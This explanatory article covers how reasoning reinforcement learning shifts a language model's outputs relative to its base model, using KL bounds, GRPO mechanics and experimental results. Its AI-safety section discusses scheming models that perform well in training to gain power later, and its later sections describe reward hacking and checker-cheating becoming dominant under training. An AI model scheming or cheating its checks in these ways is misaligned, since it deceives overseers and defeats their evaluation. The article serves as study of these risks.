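# How far reasoning reinforcement learning moves a language model from its base

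## Reasoning reinforcement learning and how distance from the base model is measured

Reasoning reinforcement learning is a late stage of training a large language model. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the correct ones more likely. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It has made models much better at long chains of reasoning, but many studies find that the trained model stays close to the one it started from. The measured distance depends a good deal on the metric and on which earlier model is used for comparison.

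A language model is a function that takes text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To produce an answer, a computer draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls a model a "base model" if it has only gone through pre-training, the long first phase of learning to predict documents. All later training is post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides post-training into training a model to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), tuning it on human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

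An RLVR run begins from a checkpoint called its starting model, which may or may not be a base model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, went straight from pre-training into reinforcement learning. Many other runs begin from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a large number of worked solutions. In those cases, a small distance from the starting model doesn't show how far SFT had already moved the model from its base.

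### One training step

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model, the current model writes a group of answers to the same problem, for example eight answers to "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" Each answer contains some reasoning and ends in a number. A program checks only the final number and gives the answer a reward of 1 if it is 24, which is correct, and 0 otherwise.

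Suppose two of the eight answers are right. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for each answer, which measures how much better it did than its group. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the standard formula, which subtracts the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, including tokens that had no effect on whether the answer was right. If only one of the eight answers had been right, its advantage would have been 2.65. If all eight had been right, or all wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

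Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Lambert explains that a variant called Dr. GRPO removes this bias by dropping the division, but this also weakens the signal from hard problems where only one sample succeeded.

Next comes the update. The optimizer raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage A and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one, by maximizing this quantity for each token:

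$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

The ratio ρ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the answer. If ε is 0.2 and a token in a correct answer had probability 0.10 when it was generated, clipping makes the expression constant once updates raise that probability above 0.12, so the token gets no further push. For a token in a wrong answer with the same starting probability, the downward push stops at 0.08.

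Clipping limits how fast the model moves but not how far. Lambert says it is common to take one to four gradient steps on a batch of answers, after which the model writes new ones and the ratio goes back to 1. A token that gained 20 per cent in each of ten batches would go from a probability of 0.10 to about 0.62. Clipping does slow the growth of rare tokens. A token at 0.001 reaches only 0.0012 in a batch before its push stops, and Lambert warns that this can keep a model from learning key reasoning steps that it seldom takes.

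Developers can add a penalty on the model's divergence from a fixed reference model, and they choose how strong it is. The reference is usually the instruction-tuned model, according to Lambert, but it can also be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. If each run in a series uses the previous run's checkpoint as its reference, each model could stay close to the one before it while the last ends up far from the base.

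In SFT on the same problem, the optimizer raises the probability of each token in a supplied worked solution, which might come from a person or a stronger model. The model doesn't generate answers, so there are no wrong ones to make less likely. SFT raises the probability of the supplied solution even if the model would have written it only once in a billion tries. RLVR is on-policy, meaning that it trains on text the current model has just produced. It doesn't directly change the probability of an answer that never appears among the samples, which is the basic mechanical reason to expect RLVR to keep the model closer to its starting point than SFT does.

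Lambert describes an experiment in which Chu and colleagues (2025) used either reinforcement learning or SFT to train models to follow a route through city streets using compass directions, then tested them with "left" and "right" instead. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT cut it to 1.3%. The experiment measures damage to a neighbouring skill, which is related to distance from the base model but isn't the same thing. SFT on a more varied set of example answers might well have done less harm.

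### KL divergence

To measure how far a model's outputs have moved, researchers mostly use KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes it is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each outcome is under P than under Q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero. People often call the divergence a distance, though Lambert points out that it isn't one in the strict sense. Swapping P and Q changes the result, and adding the divergences of successive training stages doesn't give the total divergence.

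Suppose that at some point in a solution the next token is either "Wait" or something else. The starting model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.1 and the trained model gives it 0.5. Then D(trained‖starting) is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), which comes to 0.80 − 0.29 = 0.51 nats. In the other direction, D(starting‖trained) is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5), or −0.16 + 0.53 = 0.37 nats. More extreme shifts pull the two directions further apart:

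| Probability of "Wait": starting → trained | D(trained‖starting) | D(starting‖trained) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 → 0.5 | 0.51 nats | 0.37 nats |
| 0.001 → 0.5 | 2.76 nats | 0.69 nats |
| 0.5 → 0.001 | 0.69 nats | 2.76 nats |

In the middle row, the trained model often does something the starting model almost never did. D(trained‖starting) is large there, and it would grow without limit as the starting probability approached zero. In the bottom row, the trained model has stopped doing something the starting model did half the time, yet D(trained‖starting) is only 0.69 nats. This measure, which has the same direction as the usual training penalty, can therefore make a model that has only narrowed its range of outputs look fairly close to the starting model.

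The two training methods minimize KL divergence in opposite directions. Lambert shows that SFT minimizes D(target‖model), where the target is the distribution of the example answers. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes D(model‖target), where the target is the reference model's distribution reweighted towards high-reward answers. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, a companion to Lambert's text, adds that the reinforcement learning result holds only when the penalty is used, and so doesn't cover every RLVR run.

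The divergence between two models over a whole response depends on its length, because it is the sum of their divergences at each token, averaged over responses from the model named first. At 0.001 nats per token, the divergence over a 10,000-token solution is 10 nats, which means that a typical response from the trained model is about 22,000 times less probable under the starting model. Over a 200-token answer, the same per-token figure gives 0.2 nats, a very slight change. A per-token average also doesn't show where the change occurs. A trained model that agrees exactly with its starting model except at one token in 500, where it makes the shift from 0.1 to 0.5 in the example above, also averages about 0.001 nats per token.

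### Outputs, weights and solvable problems

KL divergence measures distance in outputs, or how much two models differ in the probabilities they give to the same text. Distance in weights measures how many of the network's stored numbers training changed, and by how much. Training can also change which problems a model can solve at all, meaning those it answers correctly within some practical number of tries.

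The distance between two models' weights doesn't always match the difference in their outputs. Reordering a neural network's hidden units along with their connections can change almost every weight while leaving the outputs the same. Conversely, when two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a tiny weight change can alter which one the model picks, and therefore the rest of the solution. Number format also affects weight distance, since the common bf16 format can round small updates away.

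The size of the change in a model's outputs can also differ greatly from the change in which problems it can solve. Suppose the starting model solves a problem in 1 of 100 attempts and the trained model solves it in 90 of 100. The outputs on that problem have changed enormously, but the set of solvable problems is the same if a few hundred tries are allowed. Training could also leave a model's text almost unchanged on average while adding a step that the model practically never took before and that a whole class of problems requires. Even then, the base model would eventually write out any given proof, because a language model gives every possible text some probability. Which problems count as solvable therefore depends on the number of samples drawn, and researchers dispute what remains of RLVR's advantage when that number is large.

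### Why the distance matters for AI safety

Some people who work on AI safety want to keep models close to their starting point because they worry about scheming. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training specifically to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Such a model would do well on tests of its behaviour because doing well is part of its plan. According to Carlsmith, it would need to understand that it is in training and what training rewards, care about what happens after the current episode (roughly the stretch of activity that the reward covers), and believe that scoring well now will help it or other AIs gain power.

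If performing well is a good way to gain power, a very wide range of long-term goals would give a model a reason to perform well, while the goals developers want are much more specific. Training might happen to produce one of those many goals and then reinforce it, or it might turn a model into a schemer because that is the easiest way to increase reward. However, a schemer has to spend effort reasoning about its long-term plan, which could reduce its reward, and its goals might keep changing during training anyway. Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25% that scheming would explain much of the good performance of a goal-directed, somewhat better-than-human model that understands its situation and was trained with the standard methods of 2023.

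*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* most clearly links a model's distance from its base to the amount of optimization. It argues that several kinds of model can earn close to the maximum reward: schemers, models that want reward for its own sake, and models with a patchwork of narrower motives that together produce high-scoring behaviour. Models with the motives developers intended earn less wherever the reward is flawed and disobedience scores better. Reward alone can't determine which of the high-reward kinds training produces, so other influences must, including what the model absorbed in pre-training. According to the essay, many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without certain kinds of reward hacking (scoring well by means the developers didn't intend) that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them. This keeps their behaviour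 closer to the pre-trained model's. On this account, imitation of the pre-training text should also matter less as developers optimize harder.

One proposal is therefore to limit optimization. Developers could apply a KL penalty, clip tightly, train for few steps or let only a few parameters change, so that a mostly benign imitator of human writing doesn't change enough to become a schemer. This leaves open whether a small change in behaviour could hide a large change in motives. The proposal resembles an older idea called quantilization, in which a system picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted policy's actions instead of choosing the single best.

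Such limits sacrifice little capability only if two empirical premises hold. A model must be able to become capable while moving little from its base, and this must stay true as developers train for longer and on harder tasks. If capability requires a lot of movement, models trained under the limits will be weak. If it requires little movement today but a lot later, developers will have to give up more capability to keep the limits when the stakes are higher.

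*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* makes the fullest case that staying close to the base model is protective. Its author estimates that a few megabytes of transcripts are enough to turn a base model into a reasoning model, whereas the weights that store what it learned in pre-training take up terabytes. If so, most of a reasoning model's knowledge, including how to reason from one step to the next, comes from human text, which rarely features helpful agents who work very hard at mathematics to hide a plot. Largely for this reason, the author lowered the estimated chance of scheming from about 25% to about 15% for the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold. A commenter objected that one OpenAI model speculates at length about what the reward looks like, and that its reasoning becomes harder to read as reinforcement learning goes on. The author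 replied that those examples came from test environments built to prompt such behaviour, and agreed to narrow the claim to regular training environments.

Marks and colleagues offer some support for this view, arguing that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training mainly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. As evidence, they cite findings that tools for reading a base model's internal features usually still work after post-training. They are unsure how complete this account is and whether it will hold in future, and their employer, Anthropic, expresses the same doubt in its shorter version.

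Others expect a model's character to drift. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that the character instilled earlier may not survive reinforcement learning, which now uses at least as much compute as pre-training, on data unlike the pre-training text. It lists KL regularization as a possible remedy but says it may reduce capability and is "prone to evasion", since it doesn't target motives in particular. *RL creates split personas* predicts that a heavily trained model will adopt whichever persona is most likely to earn reward in a given context. *Why “training against scheming” is hard* argues that if training constantly pushes a model towards achieving goals, the model will eventually stop following a rule against scheming unless something pushes just as hard to maintain the rule.

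Two further objections concern the limits themselves. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* argues that staying close in KL to a model that imitates a trusted person doesn't guarantee behaviour the person would approve of. An imitator that is uncertain what the person would do gives some probability to actions the person would never take, and reinforcement learning can exploit that. Carlsmith leans towards wanting less "slack" in training, meaning less room for behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward. More slack makes it harder to predict what sort of model training will produce, and Carlsmith thinks it is wishful to hope that the uncertainty will happen to favour the goals one wanted.

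## Theory: how little a model must change to become more accurate

For one problem with a right-or-wrong check, an exact formula gives the minimum KL divergence from the base model needed to reach a given accuracy, and this minimum is small. A model that is right 10% of the time could become right every time with a divergence of 2.3 nats per response. It is much less certain that training finds the solution closest to the base model.

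### The filtered model

Suppose a starting model solves a problem with probability p. If we sample many answers and keep only the correct ones, they follow a new distribution, which we call the filtered model. It gives wrong answers probability zero and divides each correct answer's original probability by p, so the correct answers keep the same proportions relative to each other.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an example with five possible answers. Three are correct, with probabilities 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two are wrong, with probability 0.25 each. The probabilities of the correct answers sum to p = 0.5, so filtering out the wrong answers doubles them to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.

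Every answer the filtered model gives is exactly 1/p times as likely as it was under the starting model, so D(filtered‖starting) is ln(1/p). That is 0.69 nats for p = 50%, 2.3 for 10% and 13.8 for one in a million. Spread over a 10,000-token solution, 13.8 nats is about 0.0014 nats per token.

No other always-correct distribution is closer. If T is any distribution that gives only correct answers, then the starting probability of each of its answers is p times the filtered probability, and substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

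$$D(T\,\|\,\text{starting}) = D(T\,\|\,\text{filtered}) + \ln\frac{1}{p}$$

The first term on the right is zero when T is the filtered model and positive otherwise. In the five-answer example, a model that always gives the first answer is 2.30 nats from the starting model. Of this, 0.69 is unavoidable and 1.61 comes from dropping the other two correct answers. The second part can be much larger with real text. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) measured average entropies of 0.14 to 0.52 nats per token in nine models. At 0.3 nats per token, a model that always wrote one particular 1,000-token solution would be about 300 nats from the starting model.

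When ln(1/p) is used as an estimate for a real model, it must be calculated for each problem separately, because using the average accuracy underestimates the minimum change. If a model solves half its problems 50% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, its average accuracy is 25.5%, which gives an estimate of 1.4 nats, but the true average minimum is 2.6 nats.

The more serious limitation is that a distribution can be close in nats and still be impossible for the network to compute. Suppose a model guesses at random whether a 600-digit number has an even number of prime factors. It is right half the time, so the nearest always-correct distribution is only 0.69 nats away. But to match that distribution on new numbers, a network would need some way to work out the answer. The formula gives the minimum distance the outputs must move, and that minimum can be very small even for abilities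 the model has no way to acquire.

### Partial gains and KL penalties

Most training stops short of perfection. To get the minimum cost of raising accuracy from p to some higher q, split the KL divergence into three parts: the change in total accuracy, the reshuffling among correct answers and the reshuffling among wrong ones. The last two vanish if the model keeps the proportions within each group. What remains is

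$$D_{\min} = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

For a move from 10% to 90%, this is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or 1.98 − 0.22 = 1.76 nats. It is 0.37 nats for a move from 50% to 90%, and 12.1 nats for a move from one in a million to 90%.

A KL penalty sets the trade-off indirectly. If the objective is expected reward minus β times D(trained‖starting), the best distribution multiplies the probability of every correct answer by exp(1/β) and then rescales all probabilities to sum to one. This multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). A starting accuracy of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. With β = 1, the odds rise by a factor of 2.7 and accuracy reaches 23%. Accuracy reaches 45% with β = 0.5 and over 99.9% with β = 0.1.

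The same β leads to very different accuracies depending on where the model starts. Dymetman calculates that reaching 90% accuracy takes a β of about 0.23 from a start of 10% and 0.45 from a start of 50%. From one in a million, β would have to be about 0.06. Dymetman recommends that developers choose a target accuracy instead of a β. GRPO also changes how much a given β restrains the model, because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which rescales the reward.

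The direction of the penalty also matters a lot. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the best accuracy for both directions, and the formulas give these values:

| β | From 10%, penalty on D(trained‖starting) | From 10%, penalty on D(starting‖trained) | From one in a million, penalty on D(trained‖starting) | From one in a million, penalty on D(starting‖trained) |
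|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 32% | 0.0003% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 59% | 0.0007% | 50% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 91% | 2.2% | 90% |

A penalty on D(starting‖trained) rules out perfect accuracy, because it becomes infinite if the trained model gives zero probability to the starting model's mistakes. It grows only slightly when a one-in-a-million behaviour becomes a habit, so someone who wants to limit optimization in a way that keeps rare behaviour rare should use the usual direction, D(trained‖starting).

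### Whether policy gradient finds the nearest solution

Everything so far concerns the best possible distribution. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that reinforcement learning tends towards it without being told to. They start from a lemma equivalent to the result above: rejecting a model's wrong answers yields the always-correct distribution with the smallest KL divergence from that model. Their theorem then concerns policy gradient, the family of methods to which GRPO belongs. Given a binary reward and a convex family of feasible policies, it converges to

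$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi\,\in\,P^*\cap\,\Pi} D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where π₀ is the starting model, Π is the set of distributions the network can represent and P* is the set of always-correct ones. In words, training ends at the nearest always-correct policy that the network can express, even with no KL penalty.

The proof treats training as two alternating steps. The first restricts the current policy's distribution to correct answers, and the second finds the policy in Π that best fits the restricted distribution. Each round starts from the model's own distribution, so the argument applies to on-policy training but not to SFT.

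The theorem's weak point is its assumption that the family Π is convex, meaning that blending any two members gives another member. The detailed proof uses a related condition, that Π is an exponential family, in which log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalizing term. Real networks satisfy neither condition. For two settings of a transformer's weights, there is generally no third setting whose distribution over whole solutions is the average of theirs. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that networks don't meet the conditions and that this may prevent exact convergence. They offer the theorem as an explanation for a bias, which they also observed in experiments without a KL penalty.

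Other conditions are hard to meet too. The proof requires that every policy in Π give every answer some probability, but also that Π contain a policy that is never wrong. These requirements conflict if taken literally, so the always-correct policy can only be a limit that training approaches. The theorem also deals with one distribution over answers, whereas a real network shares its weights across many prompts, so an update that improves its answers to one prompt can worsen its answers to another.

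The proof also assumes that the fitting operation is exact or has errors that shrink quickly. Actual training takes only one or a few steps towards the filtered distribution before sampling again and aiming at a new one. This makes a difference even for the simplest model, which has a separate adjustable score for each answer. Suppose it gives correct answer A 8% of the time, correct answer B 2% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Plain gradient ascent on expected reward raises each correct answer's score in proportion to its current probability, so A's score initially climbs four times as fast as B's. By the time accuracy reaches 90%, the model gives A about 87% of the time and B about 3%. The KL-minimal model with the same accuracy would give A 72% of the time and B 18%.

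The total divergence is 1.87 nats, still close to the minimum of 1.76. So the theorem's conclusion can be nearly right about distance but quite wrong about which correct answers the model keeps. If training continues, B's share keeps falling towards zero.

A different update rule, natural policy gradient, avoids this drift. It rescales each step according to how strongly the parameters affect the output distribution. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (Wang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) analyses this rule and finds that, with exact gradients and a KL penalty, it moves straight toward the penalized optimum. Starting from the reference model, it raises every correct answer's score by the same amount, which preserves the correct answers' relative probabilities. When gradients are estimated from samples, the path becomes noisy.

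Dymetman's analysis of binary rewards shows that, without a penalty, every policy that gives only correct answers earns the same reward of 1, whether it always gives one correct answer or matches the filtered model. The reward therefore gives the model no reason to stay close to its base, so any tendency to stay close must come from where training starts, how it samples and how it updates the model.

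Adding a small penalty breaks the tie in favour of the filtered model, but only if the network can represent it. Dymetman gives an example where it cannot, using sequences of three tokens from a three-token vocabulary. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, and the starting model is right about 35% of the time. The trained model's last token can depend only on the middle one, so it cannot reproduce the filtered model. It put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token when β was 0.2, and 97% on one of the nine correct sequences when β was 0.1. A weaker penalty gives accuracy more weight, and the most accurate policies this model can represent put most of their probability on a few sequences.

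Collapse also occurred in a version of the model that could represent the filtered distribution, because the steep early gain in accuracy led training towards a single answer. Starting from a solution found under a stronger penalty reduced the problem. Dymetman presents the extension to language models as a qualitative prediction, and a 27-sequence toy model can't establish more than that. But it does show that a KL penalty in the objective doesn't guarantee an outcome close to the filtered model.

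### Why rare solutions are hard to learn

Nats grow with the logarithm of rarity, while the number of samples needed to find a solution grows with rarity itself. The gap between the two becomes huge:

| Starting accuracy | Minimum KL to become always correct | Chance that a group of 16 contains a success | Average number of answers per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 nats | 81% | 10 |
| 1% | 4.6 nats | 15% | 100 |
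| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 nats | 0.16% | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 nats | 0.0016% | 1,000,000 |

GRPO learns nothing from a group of samples with no success. With groups of 16 and a success rate of one in 10,000, only about one group in 625 contains a success. A run that visits the problem ten times therefore has a 98% chance of never sampling a correct answer.

One success isn't enough either. Suppose a correct answer depends on a single unlikely token, and each successful group raises that token's probability by 20%, about where clipping stops the increase. Going from 1 in 10,000 to one half takes 47 such increases. Successes come sooner as the probability rises, but the total is still around 3,750 groups, or 60,000 answers, and about half of those are needed just to double the initial probability.

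Rare successes also make the updates erratic. In the setting that Wang and colleagues study, the sampled update weights each success by the inverse of its probability, so a correct response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 gets a weight of 10,000. The sampled update is right on average, but it is usually zero and occasionally very large.

Training on other problems can help a model learn a hard one, because it uses the same weights for all of them. A model that learns to check its work on easy problems may raise its success rate on a hard problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 before ever solving that problem in training. The table therefore describes how hard it is to learn a problem by training on that problem alone.

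How a solution breaks into steps also matters. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) studies a simplified model that has a fixed set of skills and must learn which to use at each step. Only the final answer earns a reward. Training strengthens a choice if success is more likely with it than without it. When this advantage is at least some fixed amount for every right choice, the number of updates needed grows at most with the square of the number of steps. It also depends on how often the starting model makes the right choices. However, the number of updates leaves out failed attempts, because the procedure resamples each prompt until it gets a success and trains only on the successes.

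Without such an advantage, learning can take exponentially long. In one example, the model reads a row of bits and must discover which of them count towards a hidden parity (whether the number of 1s among the relevant bits is odd or even). Any wrong selection of bits still gives the right answer half the time. With 20 bits and random initial choices, making the right choice at one step raises the chance of a reward by a factor of only 1 + 1/524,288. The starting accuracy is about 50%, so the filtered model is roughly 0.69 nats from the starting model. But to be right on every input, the model must make all 20 choices correctly, which puts it 13.9 nats from random choice, and the rewards give almost no indication of which choices are correct.

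Barzilai and colleagues also construct a case in which training settles on the wrong rule. Always picking the first of two skills passes the check every time, and always picking the second passes half the time. If the starting model picks the first skill more than a third of the time, training with very large batches reaches a 100% pass rate. If it picks the first skill less often than that, training converges to 50%. The model can represent the perfect rule in both cases, but training can fail to find it when the starting model is poor.

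### What it means for an answer to be within reach

A language model gives every text a nonzero probability. Its support, the set of answers it could give, therefore can't strictly limit RLVR, though people often describe the limit that way. Wu and colleagues instead define support by a sampling budget. A question is within a model's empirical support if at least one of n sampled answers passes the check. Training can then bring a question into that support by raising the model's success rate from far below 1/n to well above 1/n.

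They also prove that ideal reweighting, in which every correct answer gains by the same factor, can never lower pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. Yet they report that a trained model can no longer solve some problems that its starting model could. If so, something other than ideal reweighting must be responsible. Possible causes include the loss of answer B in the example above and interference between problems through the shared weights.

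The argument that RLVR keeps a model tied to its base therefore concerns answers too rare to show up in sampling. Even ideal reweighting does little for an unusual method when a common one also works. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time and uses a novel method in one answer in a billion, the filtered model uses it in one answer in 100 million. The novel method becomes common only if the more familiar methods fail the check.

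Sampling also cannot establish that a model is unable to produce a solution. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 failures in a row, the success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,700 at 95% confidence. A model with that rate would be only 7.9 nats from always being correct. The same failures are also compatible with a rate of one in a trillion.

### How small steps add up

Clipping limits each update but not the whole run, and the KL divergence between the first and last models can be far larger than the sum of the divergences at each update. Suppose each update raises the odds of some behaviour by 1%, which adds a KL divergence of at most 0.000013 nats. After about 1,600 updates, a behaviour that began with a probability of one in a million has reached 90%. The divergences of the separate updates sum to less than 0.005 nats, but the final model is 12.1 nats from the starting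 model.

A penalty on divergence from a fixed starting model limits the total divergence, but some long runs periodically reset the reference to a more recent version of the model. ProRL, an NVIDIA training recipe that Wu and colleagues tested, does this. If training reaches the penalized optimum before each reset, every round multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). Ten rounds at β = 1 then have the same effect as one round at β = 0.1, raising a model's success rate from 10% to over 99.9%. A single round at β = 1 would raise it only to 23%.

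### Rare unwanted behaviour

The same arithmetic applies whether or not the selected answers are good. If a starting model does something harmful in one response in a million, a model that does it every time can be as little as 13.8 nats away. If the behaviour appears on only one prompt in 10,000, the average divergence over all prompts can be as low as 0.0014 nats per response. A KL budget large enough for a model to learn one-in-a-million solutions therefore also lets it learn equally rare misbehaviour if the reward favours it.

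The filtered model gives some protection against cheating on problems that the starting model can already solve honestly. If one in 1,000 passing answers cheats the checker, ideal filtering leaves that share unchanged. The risk is greater on hard problems. Suppose the starting model finds an honest solution once in a million tries and a way to fool the checker once in 10,000. The nearest model that always passes is 9.2 nats from the starting model, and it cheats 99% of the time.

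## Measured changes in the model's outputs

In most experiments, RLVR changes a model's outputs less than SFT does for the same gain in accuracy. The trained model and its starting model assign nearly the same next-token probabilities throughout most of a response. But small differences add up over thousands of tokens, and the total for a whole response can be hundreds of times the theoretical minimum.

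### RLVR and SFT at equal accuracy

Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on four tasks. In three, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned language model, learned to solve maths problems, answer chemistry questions or call software tools. In the fourth, OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls a robot arm, learned to pick up a can in simulation. Reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. For SFT in maths and chemistry, the researchers collected correct solutions from two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o.

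One study compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) by training dozens of models with different learning rates and other settings, then comparing the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning a new task and keeping old skills. The language models' old skills were measured on six benchmarks covering areas such as general knowledge, common sense and coding. The robot's old skills were opening and closing drawers. The reinforcement learning models improved on the new task with almost no loss of old skills. The SFT models could reach the same accuracy on the new task but forgot a lot, especially when trained on maths, where even a small gain came with a sharp drop on the old benchmarks.

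Shenfeld and colleagues needed hundreds of training runs to find out what predicts forgetting, so they built a toy task that needed little compute, using images of handwritten digits. A small network receives an image of a digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct answers for a picture of a 4. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing beforehand, and they measured forgetting as its loss of accuracy on those pictures.

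Suppose that, when shown a 4, the network gives each even digit a probability of 18% and each odd digit 2%. Any even digit counts as correct, so the network is right 90% of the time. Filtering out the odd digits gives a model that is always right and only 0.11 nats from the original network. One of the SFT versions labelled every even digit "0". A network that follows those labels perfectly is 1.71 nats from the original, though it is no more accurate than the filtered model. Reinforcement learning rewards any even digit, so it doesn't force this extra change.

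Across the toy runs, the KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and runs with either training method fell on the same curve. This divergence was D(starting‖trained), the reverse of the one in the policy gradient theorem, but D(trained‖starting) explained nearly as much, at 93%. Changes in weights or internal activations explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

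Other experiments found a weaker link between KL and forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found that GRPO moved models less in KL than SFT did and caused less forgetting. But the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52, so a straight-line fit explains about 27% of the variation, and a larger KL didn't always mean more forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a reinforcement learning model that kept more of its old skill than an SFT model despite having a larger output KL. RLVR therefore commonly produces a smaller KL than SFT, but not always, and forgetting is only a rough guide to how far a model's outputs have moved.

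### The effect of on-policy data

The smaller KL could come from training on the model's own answers or from making wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two by training on the chemistry task with four methods:

| | The model's own answers | Answers supplied from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from right and wrong answers | GRPO | SimPO |
| Learns from right answers only | 1–0 Reinforce | SFT |

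1–0 Reinforce samples answers from the current model, discards the wrong ones and trains the model to imitate the rest. It behaved much like GRPO, while SimPO, whose training data included wrong answers from another model, behaved much like SFT. 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO reached the same accuracy as SimPO and SFT with a much smaller KL divergence from the base model. This counts against the explanation by Lai and colleagues (2025) that reinforcement learning resists forgetting because it uses wrong answers.

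On-policy sampling isn't necessary either, if the supplied answers are close to what the model would have written. In the toy task, the researchers could calculate which correct labels were nearest to the starting network's own distribution. SFT on these "oracle" labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning also matched that model's trade-off between accuracy and forgetting. So forgetting depends on the distribution a model learns to match, and on-policy training is a convenient way to choose one close to the model's own. The large gap in the maths experiment is probably due in part to using DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, since its solutions may differ greatly from those of a 3B model.

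### Changes at individual tokens

Alibaba's Qwen Pilot team measured whether training changes every token slightly or a few tokens a lot. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, took responses written by a trained model and ran both it and its base model over the same text. At each position they compared the two next-token distributions P and Q using the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence:

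$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

JS divergence compares each model with the average of the two, so swapping P and Q makes no difference, and the result always lies between 0 and ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the probability of "Wait" rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the JS divergence is 0.10, about the team's threshold for a large change. If it rises from 0.001 to 0.5, the JS divergence is 0.21, about twice as large, while D(trained‖starting) is more than five times as large. JS therefore gives less weight than D(trained‖starting) to tokens that the base model almost never chose. The team dropped the least likely tokens before comparing the models, as the models did when generating text, but found the same pattern with estimates of the full distributions.

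The main comparison used Qwen2.5-32B and two models trained from it, one with DAPO and one with SimpleRL. DAPO is a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty and a looser upper clipping limit. SimpleRL uses a more constrained form of GRPO. The team tested both trained models on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition maths problems.

| | DAPO | SimpleRL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, base → trained | 8% → 45% | 8% → 26% |
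| Positions with near-zero divergence | over 83% | over 98% |
| Where divergence was large: trained model's top token was in the base model's top three | over 80% | over 90% |
| Where divergence was large: trained model's top token had a base probability below 1% | about 5% | almost none |

At about 30% of the positions with a large divergence, the top token stayed the same and only its probability changed. At most of the others, the new top token was one that the base model had already ranked second or third. The affected tokens were often ordinary function words or words that set the direction of an argument, while numerals and mathematical operators mostly stayed the same. However, the word alone is a poor predictor of a large change. "The" was among the most common tokens at heavily changed positions, but the great majority of its occurrences barely changed.

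The model with the larger gain also changed at more positions, though the two training recipes differ in several ways. A more controlled comparison varied only DAPO's upper clipping limit on a 7B maths model. The tighter limit left more positions unchanged but produced larger shifts at the positions that changed most. Tight clipping may therefore restrict where a model changes without reducing its largest changes.

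SFT on the same 32B base model changed many more positions, spread over the whole response. Fine-tuning therefore does not always produce the sparse pattern.

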